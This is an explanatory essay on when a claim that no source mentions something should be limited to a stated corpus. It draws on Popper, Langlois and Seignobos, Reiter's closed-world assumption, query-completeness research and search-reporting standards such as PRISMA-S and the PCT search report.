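# Limiting Claims of Absence to a Stated Body of Sources

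## What an absence claim says, with and without a stated corpus

An absence claim is a statement that no source mentions something, that no record of it exists, or that the thing itself does not exist. Medical reviewers make absence claims when they write that nobody has tested a treatment in some group of patients. Historians make them about events, inventors about earlier inventions, and AI systems that answer questions from documents make them when a search finds nothing. The writer can limit such a claim to a corpus, meaning a specified set of documents or records, or leave it unlimited. The claim "No study in this collection mentions the drug" needs very different evidence from "No study mentions the drug."

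An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 English-language documents dated 2015 to June 2026. A doctor asks an assistant, who may be a person or an AI system, whether any of these documents reports a trial of a certain drug in children. The assistant searches the corpus and finds nothing. The assistant could then write any of four things:

1. Our search returned nothing.
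2. No document in the corpus mentions a trial of the drug in children.
3. No document anywhere mentions such a trial.
4. No such trial has taken place.

("Mentions" here means that the document reports the trial as something that happened.) The assistant cannot infer statement 4, a claim about every clinic in the world, from statement 1, a fact about an afternoon's work, using the empty search result alone. Each step up the list needs a further premise.

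### The premise behind each step

When the assistant moves from "our search returned nothing" to "no document in the corpus mentions such a trial", it relies on recall, the chance that a search finds a relevant document in the corpus. A search for "children" will miss a paper that uses only the word "adolescents", and a search for the drug's chemical name may miss a paper that uses only the trade name. An empty result would prove the claim about the corpus only if recall were perfect; otherwise it is evidence for the claim, and possibly weak evidence.

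To conclude that no relevant document exists anywhere, the assistant also needs to know the corpus's coverage, which is the chance that a relevant document, if one exists, is in the corpus. A report in a Japanese journal, or one from 2012, is outside the invented corpus, so even a better search of that corpus would not find it.

Recall and coverage can differ widely for the same database. Bramer, Giustini and Kramer (2016), in *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews*, measured both. A systematic review is a study that tries to gather all the research on one question. The 120 reviews together included 4,795 references, and Google Scholar held 97.2% of them. An experienced information specialist's searches there retrieved 72.8% of the 4,795, but only 46.4% appeared among the first 1,000 results, which are all that Google Scholar lets a user view.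 Recall as defined above counts only the references that Google Scholar held. On that basis, recall was about 75%, so the searches missed about a quarter of the references that were there.

Coverage is harder to measure than recall because the documents that count towards it include those that nobody has found. Bramer and colleagues could count only references that the reviewers had found, whether by searching databases, following citations or leafing through journals. A relevant paper that all these methods missed does not lower their coverage figure. Recall within a corpus can, in principle, be measured fully, because someone can read the whole corpus and see what the search missed.

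Concluding that "no such trial has taken place" because "no document anywhere mentions such a trial" assumes that somebody would have recorded any trial that took place. The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos examined this reasoning, traditionally called the argument from silence, in their 1898 handbook, *Introduction to the Study of History*. They thought it failed in most cases. For it to hold, people must have observed the event and recorded it, and the records must have survived. Earthquakes, cases of rabies and stranded whales are more common than the written record suggests. Governments keep their secret acts out of print. Some historians find no complaints from peasants in the archives and conclude that the peasants had nothing to complain about. Langlois and Seignobos thought this was the origin of the belief in the "good old times".

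They did accept the argument in two situations. In the first, an author set out to list every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. The *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register, named all the provinces of the Empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. In the second, the fact would have been so striking that the author would hardly have left it out. A trial in children might not meet either condition. If a company stopped one early and never wrote it up, statement 3 could be true and statement 4 false.

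A corpus can cover nearly all the surviving sources even when the premise about record-keeping fails. A historian of antiquity may come close to reading every surviving text on a subject, because there are few such texts and the number will not grow. The historian can then nearly justify the claim "No surviving document mentions it." But most of what people wrote in antiquity is lost, so Langlois and Seignobos found the argument from silence much less useful for that period than for the nineteenth century.

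The four statements increase in strength in the sense that someone who has only an empty search result assumes more with each one, but a later statement does not always entail the one before it. "No document anywhere" does entail "no document in the corpus". "No such trial has taken place" does not entail "no document anywhere mentions one", because researchers sometimes publish trials that they made up.

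The assistant could support statement 4 by quoting a document whose author states outright that nobody has tested the drug in children, but such statements are uncommon. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the documents that five language models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, had retrieved. Negative evidence of this sort appeared in 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions and 5% to 8% of those retrieved for answerable ones. The paper's explanation is that corpora mostly record what people know and much less often what they don't know. The assistant therefore usually has no such statement to quote, and the absence claim is its own finding about a body of documents.

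### Universal claims over finite and unbounded sets

"No document in the corpus" and "no document anywhere" are both universal claims, meaning claims about every member of a class. Let M(d) stand for "document d mentions a trial of the drug in children" and let C be the corpus. Then the two claims are:

- Statement 2: for every document d in C, not M(d).
- Statement 3: for every document d, not M(d).

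Because C has 10,000 members, statement 2 is shorthand for a conjunction: not M(d₁), and not M(d₂), and so on up to not M(d₁₀₀₀₀). Someone who reads all 10,000 documents and finds no such trial has verified it. Readers make mistakes, but the task is finite. Nobody can write out statement 3 this way, because nobody can say what its terms are or where they end.

Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, distinguished "numerically universal" statements from "strictly universal" ones. His example of the first is that no human being now living on the earth is taller than eight feet. This class is finite and limited to one place and time, so someone with enough time could check every person in it. Popper therefore treated the statement as a collection of singular statements. A strictly universal statement, such as the physical law that the energy of a harmonic oscillator (an idealised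 vibrating system) never falls below a certain minimum, applies to an unlimited number of cases at every place and time. Both kinds have the same form in formal logic, but they differ in the class of things they are about. Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*, cites a simpler pair from Popper's earlier work: all stones that people throw travel in parabolas, and all throws that people have so far measured were parabolas. An absence claim about a corpus is like the statement about the measured throws.

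Popper also pointed out that one can rewrite any strictly universal statement as a denial that something exists. The conservation of energy, for example, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". "We cannot search the whole world", he wrote, to verify such a denial, but a single specimen is enough to refute it.

One document is enough to refute either absence claim. Suppose a colleague of the doctor finds a 2019 paper on a trial of the drug in forty children. If the paper is among the 10,000, both claims are false; otherwise, only the unlimited claim is. Fewer documents could refute the limited claim, so it is safer but has less content. Popper tied a statement's empirical content to the range of possible observations that would contradict it.

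Popper's distinction does not fit this case perfectly. He called the claim about the height of all living human beings numerically universal because the class is finite, even though nobody has a list of its members. By that standard, "no document written up to today mentions such a trial" is numerically universal too. It becomes strictly universal only if "anywhere" includes documents not yet written. So a finite class is not enough to make an absence claim checkable in practice. The person checking must also know which documents are in the class and be able to open them.

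### What makes a corpus closed

A closed corpus has a fixed membership, so one can say whether any given document belongs to it. A scoped absence claim is limited to a named closed corpus, while an open-world absence claim covers every source there is. Statement 2 is scoped if the corpus is closed, and statement 3 is open-world. Closing a corpus settles which documents a claim is about but not what is true outside them. It therefore differs from the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever a database does not state or imply as false.

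Closing the invented corpus requires a list of its files, or a rule that picks out exactly those files from a frozen source. The description is not enough, because far more than 10,000 English-language documents date from 2015 to June 2026.

Researchers who test AI search systems build corpora of this kind so that every system searches the same documents. One corpus in *CORE* (2026) starts from the English Wikipedia as it stood on November 1, 2023. It keeps article pages of at least 200 characters, drops redirects and cuts each article off at 200,000 characters. That leaves 6,083,989 documents, each identified by its article title. The date and the name "English Wikipedia" tie a general description to one particular class, which is the role Popper assigned to proper names. If a long article mentions something after its 200,000th character, the mention is on Wikipedia but not in the corpus.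 Defining the corpus therefore requires fixing the text of each document as well as the list of titles.

A closed corpus can be built from the open web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) took questions from BrowseComp, a test for web-browsing AI systems, and collected pages that support the answers. It then used a language model to break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and added the results as distractors. Removing duplicates left 100,195 documents for 830 questions. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus as a "closed-corpus benchmark", in contrast to tests that depend on live web access. One could check every document for a mention of the doctor's drug, but the documents were collected for 830 unrelated questions, so a claim of absence limited to this corpus could be true and still tell the doctor very little.

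A corpus can also be large. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announces an archive of 2.16 billion web pages fetched between May 8 and May 21. That is too many for a person to read, but a program could go through every file on the published list, and the list will be the same next year.

The live web has no central registry of pages, according to Google's guide for website owners, so Google's software has to keep discovering them, mostly by following links from pages it already knows. It does not visit every page it discovers or index every page it processes. A Google search covers only that index, which Google says includes hundreds of billions of pages, so an empty result shows only that the search found nothing in the index. About three in ten of the addresses in Common Crawl's May archive, 668 million, had not been visited by any of its earlier crawls, which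 gives some idea of how much any such collection leaves out. Common Crawl says that working out how much of even one website its software has captured is "a lot more complicated than you might think".

Some parts of the web can't be listed completely, even in theory. In *Web address total tops one trillion*, a 2008 iTnews story, two Google engineers explain that the number of pages is strictly speaking infinite. For example, an online calendar may have a "next day" link, and software that keeps following it gets a new page every time.

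Webpages also disappear. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) found that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. A list of web addresses is therefore a poor way to close a corpus unless someone has saved the text of the pages. *UniACE* (2026) found that some BrowseComp questions had become unanswerable because the original addresses had expired, so it moved the whole test onto saved copies and used AI agents to search for replacement pages.

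Databases that grow every day are an intermediate case. PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, lets a searcher restrict results to records added by a certain date, and Bramer and colleagues note that this makes an old search repeatable. Someone else could later check a claim about "PubMed records added by June 30, 2026", provided that nobody has since removed or altered the records. Google Scholar offers only the publication date, and its search algorithm changes from day to day, so a claim about what it returned on a particular afternoon can't be checked later.

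### The price of the limit

The doctor in the invented example presumably wanted to know whether anyone has given this drug to children under trial conditions, and did not care about the 10,000 files. The assistant can establish statement 2, but getting from there to an answer takes two more premises. The main question about scoped absence claims is therefore whether the limit makes the claim checkable but leaves out what the user wanted to know.

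Langlois and Seignobos argued that a historian may study a narrow subject using the documents at hand, even when others probably exist, on condition that "precise notice is given as to what documents have been employed". They were answering some historians who held that such a study is useful only when it exhausts the subject. Their argument is a good defence of the honesty of a scoped claim, but an honest claim may still not be useful to a particular reader.

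One could also defend the unlimited claim as a conjecture, though readers would probably not treat it as one. Popper did not count it against natural laws that nobody can verify them, since scientists propose a law and then try to refute it. The assistant might likewise offer "no document anywhere mentions such a trial" and wait for someone to produce the document. But physicists look for exceptions to their laws, while a busy doctor who reads that sentence in a report will most likely take it as a finding and stop looking.

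How well the scoped claim answers the doctor's question depends mostly on the corpus. If the 10,000 documents are whatever happened to be on a shared drive, the doctor learns very little from an absence in them. If they are every report from the places where researchers publish trials in children, the same claim comes fairly close to answering the question.

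## When a missing entry justifies the answer "no"

If an airline's timetable lists no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader can conclude that the airline does not fly that route, because the airline enters every flight it runs in the timetable. A drawer of old boarding passes is also a closed set of records, but finding none for that route does not justify the same conclusion, because the drawer holds only what one traveller happened to keep. Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied when a missing entry allows a program to answer "no" and when it allows only "unknown". They mostly work with tables of facts, which are tidier than documents, but much of their reasoning also applies to a corpus.

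### Reiter's closed-world assumption

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a technical report that became a book chapter the next year. Reiter's databases contain facts and also general rules, from which a program can derive more facts. The simplest kind of fact is a ground atom, which states that a relation holds between particular named things, such as "there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Toronto". One can apply the assumption in four steps:

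1. Write down every ground atom that the relations and names in the database allow.
2. Try to prove each atom from the database.
3. For every atom that has no proof, add its negation.
4. Answer the question from the enlarged database.

In symbols, where DB is the database and DB ⊬ A means that A does not follow from it:

enlarged database = DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A}

Suppose a timetable for three cities has two entries, a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and one from Toronto to Toulouse, and a rule that every flight out has a flight back. Three cities give nine ground atoms of the form "there is a direct flight from x to y", counting flights from a city to itself. Two of the nine are entries, and the rule yields the two return flights. The other five cannot be proved, so the closed-world assumption adds their negations, including "there is no direct flight from Vancouver to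 Toulouse". A program that makes this assumption therefore answers "no" when a passenger asks about that route. Under the open-world assumption, which treats whatever a database does not state or imply as unknown, the answer is "unknown".

The flight from Toronto to Vancouver has no entry either, but the rule implies that it exists, so the program must not add its negation. Reiter therefore tests whether an atom has a proof, not whether it is listed.

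The convention saves a great deal of data entry and storage, because most facts about most subjects are negative. An airline with 500 routes among 100 cities leaves 9,400 ordered pairs of cities unconnected, and none of them has to be entered or stored. In one of Reiter's examples, a table shows which of four teachers teach which students. To find who does not teach student B, the program removes the two teachers who have an entry for B from the list of teachers and returns the other two. Under the open-world assumption it would return nobody, because the table records only who does teach each student.

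Reiter wrote that leaving out negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the person who fills in the table does not know whether a teacher has a certain student, the missing entry will look exactly like a "no".

### Why "A or B" breaks the rule

The assumption can also make a consistent database contradictory. Suppose a database contains only the sentence "Thursday's charter flight goes to Toulouse or to Lyon", which we can write as "A or B". A has no proof, because the flight might go to Lyon, so the assumption adds "not A". B has no proof either, so the assumption adds "not B". Together with the original sentence, these imply that the flight goes to one of the two cities and that it goes to neither. The original sentence is consistent with either negation alone, but not with both.

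Something similar can happen with documents. Suppose that one of the 10,000 documents in the doctor's corpus reports that a company ran its second trial of the drug "in either children or pregnant women", but no document establishes that there was a trial in children or that there was one in pregnant women. An assistant that therefore answers "no" for both groups will contradict its own source.

Reiter proved that a large class of databases escapes the problem, though he did not have an exact description of all those that do. A clause is a list of atoms, some of them negated, joined by "or". A Horn clause has at most one atom that is not negated. A plain fact is a Horn clause. So is the rule about return flights, because "if there is a flight from x to y, there is a flight from y to x" means the same as "either there is no flight from x to y, or there is a flight from y to x". "A or B" is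 not a Horn clause, because it has two atoms without a negation. Reiter's theorem says that a consistent database made up only of Horn clauses remains consistent after the assumption has added all its negations. Roughly, this is because a Horn rule never leaves a choice open, so every rule still holds if all the provable atoms are taken as true and all the others as false.

Every Horn database is safe, but so are some databases that are not Horn. For example, a database containing "A or B" and "A" is not Horn, yet the assumption adds only "not B", which causes no contradiction.

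Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) introduced the related rule of the same name, which describes what a program can carry out. The program infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark justified this by reading the rules for P as a full list of the ways P can be true, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". For a simple timetable the two rules give the same answers, but they can differ when the search for a proof never ends. Suppose the only flights run between Vancouver and Toronto, in both directions, and a passenger can reach a city if there is a direct flight there or a flight to some other city from which the passenger can reach it. To check whether a passenger can reach Toulouse from Vancouver, the program checks whether the passenger can reach it from Toronto, which leads back to Vancouver, and so on forever. Reiter's rule gives "no" because there is no proof, while Clark's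 gives no answer because the search has not failed. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, reduces the problem to the single rule "p if p" and concludes that a sound procedure should not infer "not p" from it.

Both rules are non-monotonic, which means that new information can invalidate an earlier conclusion, unlike in ordinary proofs. If the airline adds a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse tomorrow, everything proved from yesterday's timetable can still be proved, but the answer "no" for that route no longer follows.

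### Closing only part of the world

It is reasonable to assume that an airline's own timetable is complete, but not that most collections of facts are. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys this problem for knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which people and programs compile largely from web sources. Its running example is a small knowledge base about the physicist Marie Curie, which records that she was born in Warsaw and was a citizen of Poland but lacks her Russian and French citizenships. A program that makes the closed-world assumption wrongly answers "no" when asked whether she was a French citizen. This error is over-closure, answering "no" when the evidence supports only "unknown".

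The open-world assumption avoids that error, but a program that relies on it alone can never answer "no". It has to answer "unknown" when asked whether Curie was born in Paris, even though the knowledge base gives her birthplace and people have only one. This is an example of under-closure, which means answering "unknown" when complete evidence supports "no".

One compromise is the partial completeness assumption. If a knowledge base lists at least one value for some property of a person, the program treats the list as complete. If it lists none, the program makes no assumption. Razniewski and colleagues report that the partial completeness assumption often holds in practice. It gives the right answer about Curie's birthplace but the wrong one about her citizenship, because one of her three citizenships is enough to trigger it. A more careful option is to treat a property as complete only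 when there is a reason to, such as the rule that everyone has exactly one birthplace. The table shows how a program would answer three questions under each policy.

| Policy | Was Curie a French citizen? | Was she born in Paris? | Did she have a pet? (nothing recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | no (wrong) | no | no |
| Open-world assumption | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Partial completeness assumption | no (wrong) | no | unknown |
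| Only birthplaces closed | unknown | no | unknown |

The last policy depends on a completeness statement, which declares that a database holds every real fact of a described kind. The idea goes back at least to Motro's *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (1986). Motro objected that people always made the closed-world assumption about a whole database, and proposed describing the parts for which it is correct. Suppose a music database includes every recording by domestic record companies. A list of the Beethoven symphonies on the CBS label is then complete, but a list of recordings that feature the conductor Toscanini is complete only for domestic recordings. If a search finds nothing and the empty answer is provably complete, Motro would have the program tell the user authoritatively that no such data exist.

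Completeness also depends on what a table is supposed to represent. Motro points out that a table of composers can hardly include everyone who ever composed, since many were unknown outside their small circles. The same rows may well be complete if the table is meant to cover only composers whose works the Los Angeles Philharmonic will play this season.

A program then needs a way to tell whether the statements it has are enough for a particular question. Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, showed that this is the same as asking whether new entries could change the answer. One considers all the entries that might be missing, given the completeness statements. If no possible insertion of such entries would alter the answer, the answer is complete. Levy, in *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, a patent on the method, gives the example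 of a film database that has every film from 1965 on but may lack older ones. A list of the films now showing in New York, with their directors, may be incomplete, because a cinema could be showing a film from 1950. A list of directors whose films have won Oscars since 1965 is complete. (This takes the year of the award to be the year of the film. Otherwise a film from 1964 that won in 1965 could be missing.)

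Levy acknowledges that no procedure can determine whether an answer is complete for every combination of question and completeness statements. *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an earlier method that was designed to be fast, but by Levy's account it does not always detect that an answer is complete. If a program treats every answer as incomplete unless it can certify that the answer is complete, such a failure makes the program withhold a justified "no" but does not produce a false one.

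Later researchers call this kind of completeness statement a local closed-world assumption. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues describe databases in which every entry is true but some true facts are missing. Each database comes with a set of local closed-world assumptions, which state the parts in which it is complete.

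### Complete queries: the schools of Merano

Corman, Nutt and Savković (2024), in *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries*, give an exact definition of a complete question. They compare two databases. The available database, Dᵃ, is the one that somebody has stored. The ideal database, Dⁱ, contains all the facts of the relevant kinds that hold in reality, including everything in Dᵃ. Nobody can open the ideal database, but one can reason about it. A query Q (a question put to a database) is complete if it returns the same answer on both:

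Q(Dᵃ) = Q(Dⁱ)

If a complete query returns nothing from the available database, it would also return nothing from the ideal one, so the correct answer is "no".

The definition assumes that the contents of the ideal database are well defined. Albert Einstein's hobbies are an example where they are not. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count as hobbies, so nobody can say when the list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues, who give this example, consider only kinds of fact with sharp boundaries, such as the member countries of the United Nations. The doctor's question would need sharp boundaries too. Before anyone can claim to have every trial in children, someone has to decide whether a seventeen-year-old is a child and whether giving the drug to six patients without a comparison group is a trial.

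The worked example of Corman and colleagues is a simplified school database for the Italian province of Bolzano. One table lists pupils with their class and school, a second lists schools with their type and district, and a third records which pupil learns which language. Three completeness statements hold:

- The database contains every primary school.
- It contains every pupil who attends a school in the district of Merano.
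- It contains every record of a primary-school pupil learning English.

Suppose somebody asks for all pupils at primary schools in Merano. For every pupil who fits this description, the database must record which school the pupil attends, because it has every pupil in the district. It must also record that the school is a primary school in Merano, because it has every primary school. The query will therefore find all of these pupils, so the answer is complete.

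Now suppose the question is which pupils at primary schools in Merano learn a language. The answer depends on a third fact about each pupil, that the pupil learns some particular language. The database is guaranteed to contain this fact if the language is English, but not if it is Spanish. The query is therefore incomplete, and an empty answer would mean only "unknown".

A program can run the same test on other queries of this type. It replaces the unknown pupil, school and language with made-up names, which gives it an ideal database of three facts. It then keeps only the facts that a completeness statement guarantees and runs the query on them. If the query still returns the made-up pupil, the query is complete.

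### Narrowing the question until the answer is complete

When a query fails the test, Corman and colleagues look for the closest wider or narrower query that passes. They widen the question about language learners by dropping the condition about languages, which leaves the first query, for all pupils at primary schools in Merano. They narrow it by replacing "a language" with "English". Both new queries are complete. They suggest the wider query for someone looking for a particular pupil, since the pupil is certain to be in the answer, and the narrower one for someone who wants to publish partial statistics that are already correct.

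The two directions also support different kinds of "no". If the narrower query returns nobody, no primary-school pupil in Merano learns English, but some may learn Spanish. If the wider query returns nobody, these schools have no pupils, and so no language learners. The wider query can also justify a "no" when it returns pupils. If it lists 200 pupils and Anna is not among them, she is not a language learner at a primary school in Merano, even if entries are missing from the table of languages.

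When the sources do not support a claim of absence, a careful writer narrows it. In the doctor's case, suppose that the corpus includes the whole of an official register, which lists every trial the drug's manufacturer has started since 2015, with the ages of the patients. The corpus is still incomplete for the question "Has anyone run a trial of the drug in children?", because a university hospital might have run one. For the question "Has the manufacturer started a trial of the drug in children since 2015?", it is complete, at least up to the date of the register. If the register lists no such trial, the assistant may answer the narrower question with a plain "no", which is a statement about trials and not only about documents.

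To widen a query, the program runs the test with made-up names, deletes every condition that the test failed to guarantee, and runs the test again on what is left. It repeats the test because the guarantee for one condition may have depended on another that was deleted. It stops when there is nothing more to delete, which takes at most as many rounds as the query has conditions. The result is the narrowest complete query at least as wide as the original, and it is unique apart from rewordings. Sometimes the program has to delete the conditions that specify what the user is looking for, in which case no complete wider query exists.

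To narrow a query, the program pairs each of the query's conditions with a completeness statement about the same table. It then replaces unknowns only as far as needed to make each pair match and to make the statement's other requirements appear in the query. In the Merano case, the condition "learns some language" matches the statement about English learners once the program sets the language to English. That statement covers only pupils who attend a primary school, a condition the query already includes. The program collects all the queries it can produce this way and discards any whose answers another query would always include. It can also add conditions to the original query, up to a limit the user chooses, and repeat the search.

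Narrowing is harder than widening and may have no single best result. If the database also listed every primary-school learner of German, the program could narrow "a language" to English or to German, and neither query would contain the other. The paper's type of query joins conditions only with "and", so the program could not combine the two into one query.

In other cases there is no best narrower query. Corman and colleagues prove this with another flight database, which is complete for every flight that has an onward connection. The query for all cities with an outgoing flight is incomplete, since a flight to a dead end may be missing. A narrower query, for cities on a round trip of two flights, is complete. A passenger can fly such a trip twice, so all of these cities are also on a round trip of four flights, and the query for four is complete and wider. The query for eight is wider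 still, and so on without end.

The search can also be very slow. In a small experiment on a query with one condition, the program finished almost instantly when it could add up to four further conditions. With five it took 8 seconds, with six 725 seconds, and with seven 9,083 seconds, or about two and a half hours. An earlier version of the program ran out of memory at three. A person who narrows a claim by hand usually tries only a few obvious limits, such as a country, a period or a type of source, so the delay may matter less for absence claims than for automatic systems.

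A more serious limit is that the method takes the completeness statements as given. If the statement about Merano's pupils is false, the "no" can be wrong even when every step of the reasoning is correct. Razniewski (2014), in *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, explains why one can hardly check such a statement by looking at the data. Contradictory entries are visible in the data, but noticing a missing entry requires a fuller source for comparison. The thesis grew out of work with Bolzano's school department, whose central database often lacked data from schools that submitted it late. In an invented story from the thesis, an administrator checking how a new teaching method has affected mathematics results is shocked to see that the number of middle-school pupils with top marks has apparently fallen by 37%. The schools had not yet sent in all their marks. The staff could know which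 data were complete only by keeping track of which schools had submitted theirs.

### From "not in the corpus" to "false"

A scoped absence claim needs no closed-world assumption, because it is only about the corpus. Levy's test gives the same result. Finding a paper outside the corpus could change the answer to "Has there been such a trial?" from "no" to "yes", but it cannot change the answer to "Does any document in the corpus mention such a trial?"

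Reiter's definition already separates these two statements. "A does not follow from the database" is a fact about the database that holds under both the closed-world and the open-world assumption, while "not A" is a claim about flights, teachers or trials. The closed-world assumption allows a program to infer the second from the first. In the doctor's case, the assistant relies on it when it goes from "no document in the corpus mentions a trial in children" to "no such trial has taken place".

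*Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (Darari, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) contains an example about a fictional space mission with two crew members, Tony and Ted. The data list one child for Tony and none for Ted. From these data alone, one can say only that they record no children for Ted, since he may have some. If somebody adds a statement that the data include all of Ted's children, it follows that he has none, even though the entries about him are the same.

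The difference is easy to miss because the word "closed" can describe both a collection and the world. One can close any collection of documents by freezing it, including the drawer of boarding passes, but closing the world requires a reason to believe that whatever is missing from the collection is false. The answer "no" can also hide the difference. If the doctor asks, "Are there any trials in children?" and the assistant replies, "No", it may mean that it found none in the files or that none took place. Researchers have to test whether language models respect this difference, since the logic only determines which answer they should give.

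An assistant that has searched the corpus without reading all of it still makes a small closed-world assumption, about its search results rather than the world. It treats the results as a complete list of the documents that mention a trial and concludes that no other document does. That is safe only if the search has perfect recall.

Razniewski and colleagues assume for simplicity that everything in the knowledge base is true, and the definition of a complete query implies the same, since its ideal database contains everything in the available one. Documents in a corpus can't be assumed to be true, because a document can report a trial that never happened. An assistant answering a question about the world from a corpus is therefore justified in saying "yes" only if the relevant document is right, and "no" only if the corpus would have contained a report of any such trial. If nobody can vouch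 for the corpus's coverage, the assistant may still be able to estimate it, but an estimate can only make the absence of a trial more or less probable.

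## Choosing the corpus and stating its boundaries

A reader can check a scoped absence claim only if they know which documents it covers. The writer identifies these in a boundary statement, which describes the corpus precisely enough for someone else to decide whether a given document belongs to it. If the assistant in the invented example had written only that it looked through "a collection of medical papers", the doctor's colleague, who had the 2019 paper on forty children, could not have told whether that paper refuted the claim.

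A sensible way to start choosing a corpus is to imagine that the answer is "yes" and ask where the evidence would be. If somebody had tested the drug in children, there might be a journal article, a conference abstract, an entry in a trial register or a report to a drug regulator. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) explain in *PRISMA-S* that databases of journal literature are skewed towards English-language publications with positive results. They add that much conference research never reaches a journal, particularly if the results were statistically negative, and that trial registers list some unpublished studies. A corpus of journal articles is therefore especially likely to lack a children's trial that failed.

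### Three established practices

Medical reviewers, patent examiners and American government agencies must all report searches that may have found nothing, and they have written rules for doing so.

PRISMA-S is a 16-item checklist for reporting the searches behind a systematic review. Rethlefsen and colleagues began with 405 candidate items from 61 sources and reduced them through surveys of experts, a conference and two rounds of public comment. A reviewer who follows the checklist names every database and the platform used to search it. The reviewer also lists any registers, websites and personal contacts, copies out each search exactly as it ran, justifies any limits, and gives the date of the last search and the number of records from each source. Because the checklist covers only how to report a search, a reviewer could comply with all 16 items after a poor search, but readers would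 be able to see that it was poor.

An inventor who applies for patents in several countries through the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) receives an international search report (form PCT/ISA/210), which lists earlier disclosures that bear on whether the invention is new. The World Intellectual Property Organization administers the treaty, and Rule 43 of its *Regulations under the PCT* governs the report's contents. The examiner must give the date the search ended and the patent classes it covered. Every examiner consults a set of collections known as the minimum documentation. An examiner who also searches other patent collections must, when practicable, identify the kinds of documents, countries, periods and languages. Naming the databases is optional. If the examiner did not search for some of the features the inventor wants to protect, the form lists them with the reasons.

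Rule 803(10) of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence covers testimony about missing public records. Such testimony can matter when the government accuses someone of failing to file a tax return or register a firearm, which are examples from *§ 33.13 Absence of Public Records*. Under the text in the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, which took effect in 2013, a witness may testify that "a diligent search failed to disclose a public record" to prove that the record does not exist. The same testimony may be used to prove that "a matter did not occur or exist" only if a public office regularly kept records of matters of that kind. The rule thus requires more for a claim about the world than for a claim about records. The extra condition resembles a completeness statement, although an office can keep records regularly and still miss some. The rule only allows the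 court to hear the evidence and does not oblige anyone to believe it.

The other standard comes from lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request records from federal agencies. When an agency finds little or nothing, the requester can ask a court to examine the search. The D.C. Circuit (2005), a federal appeals court, ruled against a man who had requested investigative records about himself. It accepted the agencies' affidavits "setting forth the search terms and the type of search performed" and stating that they had searched all files likely to contain such records. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the question for the court is whether the search was adequate, not whether other relevant documents might exist. A ruling for the agency therefore does not establish that no record exists, because one may be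 somewhere the agency had no reason to search.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

**Database, platform and version.** The name of a database does not fully identify what somebody searched. Rethlefsen and colleagues note that MEDLINE, a large database of medical literature, is available through at least ten platforms. These differ in how they handle phrases and word endings, and in whether they search the full text or only the abstract and keywords, so the same search terms can give different results on two platforms.

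Patent offices are less strict. WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* tell examiners that they need not say how they reached a database. The UK patent office prints a short standard title for each database, usually the same one whichever platform the examiner used. Its list, *Standard titles for online database names*, warns that a title does not imply a search of the whole database, or even of the whole of any one of its component files. The missing detail does little harm when the examiner has found a relevant document, because anyone can read it. But when the search has found nothing, a reader who sees "MEDLINE" on the form cannot tell how much of MEDLINE the examiner searched.

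*Effects of resistance training on quality of life, fatigue, physical function*, a review of exercise during chemotherapy, states its boundaries better. It names five sources with their providers, such as "CINAHL (EBSCOhost)", and says that the search covered each source from its beginning to 18 September 2023. But one of the five is "Web of Science (Clarivate)", a platform that provides access to several databases, including MEDLINE, so the name alone does not show which databases the claim covers.

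The contents of a named collection can also change. WIPO's *Broader Data, Stronger Rights* announces that the minimum documentation for patent searches gained 19 national collections on January 1, 2026. An examiner who searched the minimum documentation in December 2025 and another who searched it a month later could both truthfully report that they found nothing, but the later search would have covered more patents.

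*Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer et al., 2017) measured how many relevant references different combinations of databases retrieved. Searches of MEDLINE and Embase, another large medical database, together retrieved at least 95% of the relevant references in only 48% of the reviews. Adding Web of Science and Google Scholar retrieved every relevant reference in 72% of the reviews. These figures combine coverage with recall, and they are generous because the calculation ignores references that no database search retrieved.

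A reviewer who averages the results of fifty trials can often miss two of them without changing the average much. A threshold of finding 95% of the relevant studies is much less reassuring for a claim of absence, because the missing 5% may include the one study that refutes "no study exists".

The right database also depends on the subject. *Database selection and data gathering methods in systematic reviews of qualitative research* (2021) checked seven databases for 501 references from 26 reviews of qualitative diabetes research, which relies on methods such as interviews.

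| Database | Share of the 501 references | Lowest share for any one review | Reviews that searched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 97.0% | 84.6% | 1 of 26 |
| Scopus | 92.2% | 50.0% | 4 of 26 |
| Embase | 88.4% | 60.0% | 12 of 26 |
| MEDLINE/PubMed | 87.0% | 62.5% | 26 of 26 |
| CINAHL | 77.1% | 25.0% | 20 of 26 |
| Web of Science | 77.1% | 50.0% | 8 of 26 |
| PsycINFO | 38.9% | 0.0% | 12 of 26 |

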